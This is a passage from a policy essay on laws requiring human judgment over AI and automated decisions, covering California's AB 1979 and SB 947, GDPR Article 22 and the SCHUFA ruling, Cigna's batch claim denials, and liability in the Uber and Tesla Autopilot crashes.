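| 9 April | No AI that replaces professional judgment |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on AI output, and a professional must exercise independent judgment when approving one |
| 2 July | Reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment |
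| Enacted, 30 September | The same duty, but without specific penalties for hospitals and clinics |

The March draft came close to banning all delegation to AI. It covered assessing patients, teaching them about their condition, and handing them over to another nurse at the end of a shift. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the nurses' union wanted a "human in command" and rejected what it called the "false promise" of a human in the loop, in which AI makes the decision and a clinician signs it.

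The committee, which Bonta chairs, cited evidence that supports the nurses. In a 2023 experiment, clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-ray images. They were right 73% of the time on their own and 76% to 78% of the time with a well-designed AI model, but only 62% of the time with a systematically biased one. Explanations of the AI's output did not prevent the drop, and neither did the clinicians' freedom to reject its answers, which was much like the freedom AB 1979 now protects.

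The committee also described research on AI that drafts replies to cancer patients. The research suggested that doctors who meant only to save time on writing might adopt the AI's view of the patient's condition. A hospital may regard such drafts as paperwork, although they can change the advice a patient receives.

Doctors' groups and hospitals criticized the March draft for banning too much. The California Medical Association said it would effectively prohibit AI in core clinical work even when a doctor directly supervised it. A ban on AI in any activity requiring judgment could have removed systems that alert nurses when a patient is getting worse, because those systems are useful for informing a nurse's judgment. Legislators narrowed the ban in early April to AI that replaces judgment, then changed it two weeks later to a ban on relying solely on AI.

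The hospitals still objected. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a letter from the California Hospital Association to the Assembly, Farouk (2026) asked legislators to delete the whole section on clinical AI. He argued that "clinical decision" was broad enough to cover a routine alert in a patient's electronic record, and that the duty was unenforceable because a hospital would have to ensure something only the clinician could do. He added that state rules on sharing patient records already require hospitals to use software that sorts and ranks information, so they would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on it.

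The second argument is partly right, because a hospital cannot make a doctor think. But the hospital decides how many orders she must review in an hour and whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, and both affect whether she checks the AI's work. Legislators could have addressed this argument by regulating those conditions, for example by limiting batch approvals.

Cost also played a part. The California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), an analysis written for the floor vote, summarises the objections of a coalition that included the health group Kaiser Permanente and the electronic records vendor Epic. The coalition said its members would have to redesign or disable many tools, create audits to demonstrate independent judgment, and lose productivity. Some of that loss would come from the extra paperwork. But if having to exercise independent judgment would also slow clinicians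 down, then part of the tools' saving had come from clinicians not exercising it.

On 1 July Bonta accepted amendments from the Senate's health committee that deleted the sole-reliance rule and softened the duty. She told the committee that the changes removed a definition critics had called overly broad, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Health* (2026). The hospital association, Kaiser, the medical association and the state's radiologists said at the hearing that they were moving to neutral on the bill. In a letter at the end of the month, Farouk wrote that his association had changed its position because of the amendments. The committee approved the bill 8–0. The Senate's privacy committee had split 7–2 in June over a version that still had the sole-reliance rule.

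Some who welcomed the change had no money at stake. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, supported the bill, although its *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that staff had worried that a ban on replacing "professional judgement" was too broad without a definition.

### Who enforces it

The state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by doctors. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board can ask a court for an injunction. The law also lets boards and enforcement agencies use any other remedy they already have.

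Hospitals face less liability. The March draft tied violations to existing hospital law, under which a wilful or repeated violation is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $1,000, up to 180 days in jail, or both. It also classed any violation as unfair competition, which would have let the state's lawyers sue. The July version still penalized hospitals and clinics. The enacted version has neither of the March provisions, and legislators moved it from the health code to the code that governs businesses and professions. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026) shows that Farouk had complained about the penalties in June.

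The lost fine was small. In the earlier example, a firm saves $18 on each decision it rubber-stamps, so 56 such decisions would cover $1,000. The risk of jail or a state lawsuit probably mattered more. A state lawyer might still sue under California's unfair-competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice, but the hospital could now dispute whether that law applies.

The Medical Board may therefore find it easier to discipline the doctor who clicked "approve all" than the hospital that gave her ten minutes. It expects ordinary enforcement to cost it little, but warns that seeking an injunction could lead to major litigation costs. A doctor whose employer controls her workload could end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, with her career at stake.

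AB 2575, a companion bill to AB 1979, would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for relying on AI or declining to. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that the real cause of an injury was a clinician's failure to override the AI. Newsom vetoed it. Holland & Knight reports that he considered its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical knowledge to judge clinical care. AB 1979 requires that nurses remain able to disagree with the software, but a nurse whose manager punishes her for disagreeing too often has to rely on other laws.

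### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois applied a stricter rule to therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if the client consents, for support such as transcribing a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

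The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the maker of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, had closed it to users in Illinois, while some other companies had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. Ash's maker complained that the ban had removed apps like its own but left general chatbots alone.

This is some evidence that a licensing ban can deter a firm even without a lawsuit. But Illinois has only about 4% of the US population, so a national company loses little by leaving. A national ban would threaten the company's entire business, giving it far more reason to fight the ban or relabel its product as "wellness".

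California considered a similar rule in SB 903. The bill would have required a professional to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans, and would have barred AI from communicating with patients as a therapist unless the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. Newsom vetoed this bill too, because he thought its definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools. The exception would have made the ban depend on evidence, since a company could have exempted its product by showing the FDA that it was safe and effective.

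### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah, by contrast, announced an agreement in January 2026 with the company Doctronic that allows AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The state temporarily waived rules that would have prevented this. A state office grants such waivers to AI companies so that Utah can test a product before deciding whether to change the law. The programme excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. At launch, a renewal cost $4.

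Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acted alone. This is a sensible but limited first test. Even if the doctors found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 per 100,000 renewals. They may also miss errors because of automation bias.

At launch, the company said its AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, and agreement with doctors on problems like a sore throat is weak evidence that the AI will notice when a patient should stop taking a drug she has used for years. Results from the renewals themselves, including how many patients were later harmed, would be more informative.

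Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. An injured patient may therefore have someone to sue, but once the initial reviews end, no doctor risks her licence on an individual renewal. Utah has kept legal liability in place for these decisions but given up both functions of the licence. The state can still end the agreement, which would hurt a company much as losing a licence hurts a doctor.

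### The case for exemptions

Many patients who use such a service would otherwise get no renewal at all, or get it late. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug for high blood pressure, and 50 of them stop for a month because they can't get an appointment. If AI renews all 1,000 prescriptions and makes ten errors, the exemption prevents 50 interruptions but causes ten errors. It is worthwhile unless the errors are, on average, more than five times as harmful as the interruptions. A ban avoids the ten errors, which are easy to trace to the AI, but few people would blame the ban for the 50 interruptions.

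Price matters for the same reason. If a renewal costs $40 at a clinic and $4 through the software, a patient who needs six a year saves $216 by using the software. That saving may determine whether an uninsured patient takes the drug.

The shortage of care could also get worse. Bonta told the Senate's health committee that 1.1 million Californians could lose their public health coverage over the next few years because of new federal work requirements alone, as estimated by the California Health Care Foundation. She feared that hospitals short of money would turn to AI to cut costs. But people who lose their coverage will also find it harder to see a doctor, so the estimate supports exemptions as well as bans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) acknowledges that AI could expand care in remote and underserved areas.

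The doctor may also do little in a routine renewal already. If she approves 40 renewals between appointments without opening the files, requiring her licence adds a delay and a signature but hardly any judgment. Patients would then lose little protection without her, and she would have more time for cases that need it.

The evidence on AI therapy is more mixed. The Assembly's health committee describes a 2025 trial in which people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot had an average 51% reduction in symptoms. It also describes a Stanford test in which therapy chatbots failed to recognise signs that a user was suicidal, and one supplied information that could have helped him harm himself. A product that passed a good trial should be regulated differently from an untested one, but a ban on all AI therapy covers both.

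These arguments are strongest for decisions that are frequent, simple and easy to reverse. A doctor can correct a mistaken prescription renewal at the next blood test, if someone orders the test. A wrong cancer diagnosis is harder to correct, and a price of $4 would be a poor reason to risk one.

### Patients' safety and professionals' incomes

Licensing also limits competition. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that doctors used it to restrict their numbers and raise their incomes. A rule that keeps AI out of licensed work could do the same, and the people who benefit have an obvious reason to call it a safety measure. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet for the original bill, presents the bill as protecting patients, but the union also represents nurses whom hospitals might replace with AI.

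The nurses may still be right about safety despite their self-interest, and their opponents had money at stake too. The medical association, the dentists and the radiologists all opposed the stricter drafts, even though these would have reserved more work for them. A doctor who owns a practice can earn more if software lets her treat more patients, while a hospital nurse may lose shifts and gain nothing. That might explain why the two professions took opposite sides, but it is a guess about their motives.

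The extra income also gives the board its power to deter doctors. In the earlier example, the doctor stood to lose $3 million because her licence was worth $150,000 a year to her. If AI took over enough of her work to reduce that to $30,000 a year, losing the licence would cost her $600,000, and the threat of losing it would deter her less. A state that wants doctors to fear for their licences has to keep those licences valuable, and patients pay for this through higher prices.

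### Does the ban resist cost pressure?

Medical licensing seems able to sustain a ban despite competition, because the same authorities regulate every clinic in a state and treatment without any doctor is fairly easy to detect. A clinic in Los Angeles cannot lawfully replace its doctors with AI to undercut a neighbouring clinic.

Clinics also compete with software companies. AB 1979 treats a business that offers a health chatbot to consumers as a health care provider, but only under medical privacy law. The Medical Practice Act still forbids such a business to practise medicine. According to the Assembly's health committee, developers say that their tools don't diagnose or treat anyone. But a woman who asks a chatbot about a rash may act on the answer instead of booking an appointment, and the clinic then loses her business to a company that doesn't need a licence.

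Legislators also face this pressure. In California it changed the bill before passage, and in Utah it produced an open exemption. Illinois kept its ban, but one state's ban on a young industry is a mild test of whether bans can withstand the pressure. Bans will be harder to keep when a cheap service has many satisfied users and patients in a neighbouring state ask why they can't have it.

An exemption like Utah's at least has a list of drugs, an initial review period and a state office that can end it. A California hospital could get nearly the same result by having one doctor approve 60 orders at once with a button, and it would not need permission or have to publish the results.

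## Bans on relying solely on a machine: dismissals, insurance denials and data protection law

Bans on relying solely on a machine now cover loans, dismissals and health insurance claims. Firms make these decisions in huge numbers and save money on each one that nobody reviews. Every such ban raises the question of whether a person's approval counts as a decision, for example when a doctor approves 60 orders with one click.

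### Article 22 and the score that was a decision

The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

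The ban has three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that someone at the firm intervene. Article 22 doesn't say who at the firm must intervene, and penalties fall on the firm.

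The word "solely" left an obvious loophole. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every automated refusal, and then argue that a person had decided.

The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that sells lenders a score estimating how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender turned down OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

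That argument would have left OQ with nobody to ask about the score. The lender that refused the loan generally would not know how SCHUFA had produced it, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed it had made no decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if the person affected never complains.

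Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that bank employees' possible involvement made no difference, because they followed the score almost every time. The employees had formal authority over the loan, but the Court looked at what determined the outcome in practice.

A court can apply this test without knowing what a loan officer was thinking. If a bank's staff refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants who score below its threshold, the score is very probably a decision under the judgment. If they approve 300, it probably is not. The Court did not specify the refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision.

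The test is also weak because a loan officer who studies every file and agrees with an accurate score 99% of the time produces the same figures as one who never opens a file. A bank that wanted to avoid Article 22 could tell its staff to overrule the score now and then, without asking them to review anything properly.

The judgment did not end credit scoring. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law authorises credit scoring under the second exception, though the German court had seriously doubted that it does.

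### Britain relaxes the rule and the EU considers it

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A firm may now generally make significant decisions by software alone. It must tell people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and have a person intervene if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature doesn't exempt a firm from the rules, though they are now much easier to comply with.

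The saving comes from reviewing cases only on request. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year and a proper review costs £20. Reviewing every refusal before it is issued costs £200,000. If the lender reviews only on request and 5% of the applicants ask, it pays £10,000, and the other 9,500 never get a person's decision. Some of them will have been content with the refusal, but others won't have known they could ask for a review.

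Ministers said the legislation would help the economy grow, and estimated that it would add £10 billion over ten years. That estimate covers the whole package, including unrelated measures such as digital identity services, so it doesn't show how much relaxing Article 22 would add.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It concerned the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A strict judge might hold that automation is not necessary if a clerk could decide the application. The Commission's wording would let a firm use the exception even then. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

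The Commission justified the package by citing "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness" (quoted in Agence Europe). *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. Like the British figure, this is for the whole package.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, appear to have resisted the change to Article 22. An early Council compromise text seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of that position, covers the main GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22, so the final position probably omits the change too. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position in late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council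 backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the two bodies must then agree on a text. Until they do, Article 22 applies as the Court read it in SCHUFA.

The GDPR also covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU, which weakens the argument that the ban makes European firms less competitive. An American lender that turns down a customer in Berlin has to follow the same rule as a German one, and gains an advantage only if regulators fail to enforce the rule abroad. The ban may still make loans more expensive.

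### California's second threshold

California tried a different way of closing the gap for dismissals and discipline at work. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Automated management software is already common. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported having at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

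Under the enacted text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition covers software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. According to the National Law Review, it could include productivity scores, software-analysed attendance records and customer ratings.

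The law also requires an employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output, even if not solely, to direct a person to corroborate the decision. She may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

This requires more than a signature, but the law also lets her corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner was idle for 90 minutes a day. A manager opens the scanner log, finds the same 90 minutes and confirms the dismissal. The log won't show whether the scanner was faulty or the packer was training a new colleague, though a five-minute talk with his supervisor might. In the summer of 2026 the bill still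 required an "independent investigation", according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, but the enacted text does not.

The law doesn't define "primarily relies" either. Suppose software ranks 200 salespeople, and a manager spends half an hour on the file of each of the bottom ten before dismissing six. The employer could say that it relied mainly on her judgment. But she reviewed those ten files because of the ranking, and none of the six would have lost their jobs without it. An employer that uses several systems could also argue that it did not rely primarily on any of them. ITPro describes a lawsuit in which current and former Meta employees allege that the company combined AI assistants, keystroke monitoring and algorithmic rankings to choose people for layoffs. Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) predicts that the meaning of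 "primarily relies" will be the central dispute in early cases.

This threshold also affects whether an employee finds out that software was used. An employer that primarily relied on a system must tell the employee so in writing, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and provide someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. An employer that believes it relied on the software only in part does not have to give notice, so the employee may never know to challenge its use.

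The burden of proof partly makes up for this. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. Crowell & Moring therefore advises employers to document each reviewer's analysis, and warns that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the law. But the clause, apparently through a drafting slip, applies to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the law's main duties concern discipline and termination. An employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift for a dismissal, although the same sentence of the clause later refers to termination.

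California's Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors can sue. The penalty is $500 per violation. If proper corroboration takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100, so the penalty alone deters an employer only if the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. Lawsuits may also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would matter more to a large company. The law gives employees no separate right to sue, but the National Law Review notes that they may try to use a California statute that lets workers claim penalties for labour violations on behalf of themselves and colleagues.

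### What the veto removed

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. HR Dive reports that the bill also covered hiring and promotion, and that Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Fisher Phillips says SB 7 would have required employers to disclose almost any use of an automated system, including basic scheduling software. SB 947 requires a notice only after a dismissal or disciplinary decision.

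Legislators cut the new bill further before passing it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed a worker's right to sue for damages and replaced a right to 12 months of the worker's own data with a right to a description of it. They also dropped "deactivation" (a delivery or ride-hailing app shutting out a driver) from the bill. The final law protects only employees, so it excludes many gig workers, whose only manager may be an app.

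The objections were mainly about the cost and confusion of complying. BSA, a trade group for software companies, complained that the bill would create "yet another framework" for automated employment decisions. That is a fair point about paperwork, since someone who runs a small firm may struggle to work out which California rule applies to scheduling software. But a narrower notice duty would have met that objection without also removing drivers or the right to sue.

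### How Cigna's doctors denied claims

Health insurance shows how little a person may do even when the law requires a human decision. Many American states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, carried out these reviews.

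Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It was more than a decade old and much simpler than today's AI. It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for a given illness, and flagged claims that didn't match. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time, or a fifth of a second per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 10,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors.

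Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. It declined to answer further questions. But the former doctors said the numbers in the company's spreadsheet were denials.

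Batch signing made it profitable to deny small claims. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated that PxDx would reject 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost. Cigna added the test.

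The requirement for a doctor's review had therefore protected patients partly because each review took a doctor's time. Once doctors could sign in a second, that protection was gone, although a licensed doctor's name still appeared on every letter.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the letters after his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

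Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A loss of a few hundred dollars is too small for most people to fight over, as in Shavell's analysis of victims who don't sue. The doctors also had little reason to slow down, since Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled.

Other insurers may have used systems like Cigna's. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the work on PxDx, said his group had built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, and other executives described versions of it across the industry. An insurer that paid doctors to open every file would have had higher costs than these rivals or had to pay many more small claims.

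Muney defends the system by saying that it stopped payment for unnecessary care and that everyone gains when health care costs less. He may be right about many of the insurance claims. But a patient with an unusual condition needs someone to notice that the list doesn't fit, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

### New state laws on denials

Several states, including California (SB 1120), Washington (SB 5395) and Georgia (SB 444), have since passed laws about AI in insurance denials. The laws differ in what they require of the person involved.

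Georgia's law takes effect in January 2027. According to WSB Radio, it blocks health insurers from using AI alone to make coverage decisions and requires a person to sign off on a denial. Its sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, is a doctor and wants someone who understands the medicine to make the decision. But Cigna's doctors understood medicine and signed every denial. If Georgia's regulators accept a signature as proof that a person made the decision, an insurer there could run a system like PxDx with a newer model in place of the list.

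Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's own circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file has plainly not met this requirement. It would be harder to show that a doctor broke the law if they opened each file for 20 seconds and read an AI summary of the patient's history.

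Both laws let insurers use software to approve claims. This makes sense if a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful payment, and it usefully gives insurers a reason to pay small claims. If a proper review costs $200 and the disputed test costs $135, an insurer that has to do the review before it can refuse will usually pay. Enforcing such a law strictly might therefore lead to fewer denials of small claims rather than more doctors reading files. Premiums would rise to cover the extra payments, including some for unnecessary tests.

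Insurers could also set stricter standards for themselves. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues examined how insurers and health care providers govern their use of AI in these decisions. They concluded in January 2026 that this internal oversight had not fully ensured responsible use. This is to be expected, since insurers pay for careful reviews but patients get most of the benefit.

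### What a regulator would have to measure

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to measure. Requiring a minimum time would stop rubber-stamping as crude as Cigna's but not much else, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

The reversal rate, or how often reviewers overrule the machine, is a more relevant measure but easy to misread. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. A careful doctor finds and reverses 40 of the wrong ones, for a reversal rate of 4%. A colleague who reverses 40 denials at random, to look diligent, has the same rate but corrects only about two errors. A regulator who required a minimum rate would encourage random reversals and penalise reviewers whose software was rarely wrong.

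Appeals reveal even less. If 5% of the 1,000 patients appealed at random, their appeals would uncover only two or three of the 50 wrong denials. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the actual number would be higher, but most of the errors would still go undetected.

A regulator could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that the insurer's doctors had upheld. In a sample of 200, they should find about two wrong denials if the careful doctor had reviewed them, and about ten if her colleague had. At $200 a review, the sample would cost $40,000, which is not much to check an insurer that denies 150,000 claims a month. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed, would serve the same purpose. Both methods need cases where experts can agree on the right answer, so they would work better for a blood test than for a dismissal,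 where two fair managers might disagree.

None of the main laws requires a firm to test whether its reviewers catch errors. SB 947 doesn't oblige an employer to record how long a review took or how often reviewers rejected the software's output, though the burden of proof gives it a reason to. SB 1120 opens insurers' AI tools to inspection but sets no minimum time for a review. The GDPR requires firms to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles but doesn't specify this kind of evidence. California's privacy regulations, which apply alongside SB 947, define human involvement more fully. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But these regulations don't require firms to test their reviewers either.

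A federal rule comes closer for some insurers. From 2026, Medicare Advantage and certain other health plans must publish how often they deny requests to authorise treatment in advance, how often they approve them on appeal, and the average time between request and decision. That average measures how long patients wait, which can be a week even if a doctor spends one second on the file. The rule also wouldn't have covered PxDx, which handled claims submitted after treatment.

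Insurers could easily report more. Cigna already counted each doctor's PxDx cases every month, so a regulator who asked for those counts could have seen that one doctor was denying about 60,000 claims a month.

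## Driving automation and product liability: moving responsibility from the driver to the maker

By law, an insurer that denies claims in batches still needs a doctor's signature. Carmakers, however, can choose between selling a car that steers itself while a driver watches the road and trying to build one that needs no driver. Their choice depends partly on who pays after a crash.

Engineers sort cars into levels by how much of the driving is automated. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over as long as it stays within the conditions its maker designed it for. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver keeps formal authority the whole time.

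### Careless drivers and defective cars

Most lawsuits over car crashes concern a driver's negligence. Someone who runs a red light while reading a message has taken less care than a reasonable driver would, so she pays for the harm. Carmakers long blamed crashes on reckless individuals, and Ralph Nader challenged this in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* by spreading the responsibility more widely (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026, *Unsafe at any AUC*).

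A victim can also sue the maker for selling a defective product. Lawyers call this strict product liability, but it is narrower than strict liability in Shavell's models, where whoever causes a harm pays for it. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. The risk-utility test is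 close to negligence, because the jury compares the design with what the maker could reasonably have done. Under either test, the maker's natural defence is to blame the driver.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez as a safety driver to watch the road and brake if the software made a mistake. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the software failed to classify Herzberg correctly and that Vasquez was streaming a television show.

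Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and driver supervision. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A second person might not have helped, since two-person crews in the flight simulator made as many errors as people working alone. But only Uber could decide the crew size, the shift length and when the software would brake.

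Htin argues that because attention fades when a machine is mostly reliable, the law demands that people act just when they are least able to. Vasquez was able to brake, and it was her job to do so when needed. Uber paid compensation for the death, but only Vasquez faced prison. This made her a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs blame for the company, which had designed the job.

### Benavides v. Tesla

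In the Tesla case the driver was a customer, George McGee. On 25 April 2019 he was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

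McGee admitted he hadn't been looking. He said he knew it was his job to react to a stop sign, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or mitigated the crash. In Tesla's view, this made McGee the sole cause.

The judge's pre-trial order also lists facts that support holding Tesla responsible. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but did not warn McGee of them or brake. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In the three months he owned the car, McGee received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned it on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

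Tesla's publicity also suggested that the driver was a formality. In an earlier commercial, the company said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would be shocked if human intervention did not make driving less safe by the following year, and he compared drivers to elevator operators. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. But he believed a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle.

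The case went to trial as a claim about design and warnings. According to the defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge dismissed the claim that Tesla had misrepresented its product, because the company owed these victims no direct duty. The victims mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

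Alan Moore, one of the victims' experts, said Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns. Under that rule, McGee would have lost the feature repeatedly. Mary Cummings, the other main expert and the engineer who had described decision aids as a "moral buffer", testified that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. She conceded that no specific study showed that Tesla drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. The claim that he would have watched the road without Autopilot was therefore an inference, although the federal road safety agency had also concluded that Tesla's controls did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged.

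In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Those sums represent a third of the total harm, which works out to about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

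Both sides were partly right, because McGee was in the best position to prevent the crash in the five seconds before it, and Tesla could have made such crashes less likely in every car it sold. A court that considers only those last seconds will nearly always blame the driver.

### Why the victim's identity matters, and the appeal

Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, as Marquette University Law School points out. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Suppose ten crashes each cause $10 million of harm, eight to the driver and two to a bystander, and juries always assign the maker 33% of the fault. The maker would pay nothing for the eight drivers and $6.6 million for the two bystanders, which is less than 7% of the total harm.

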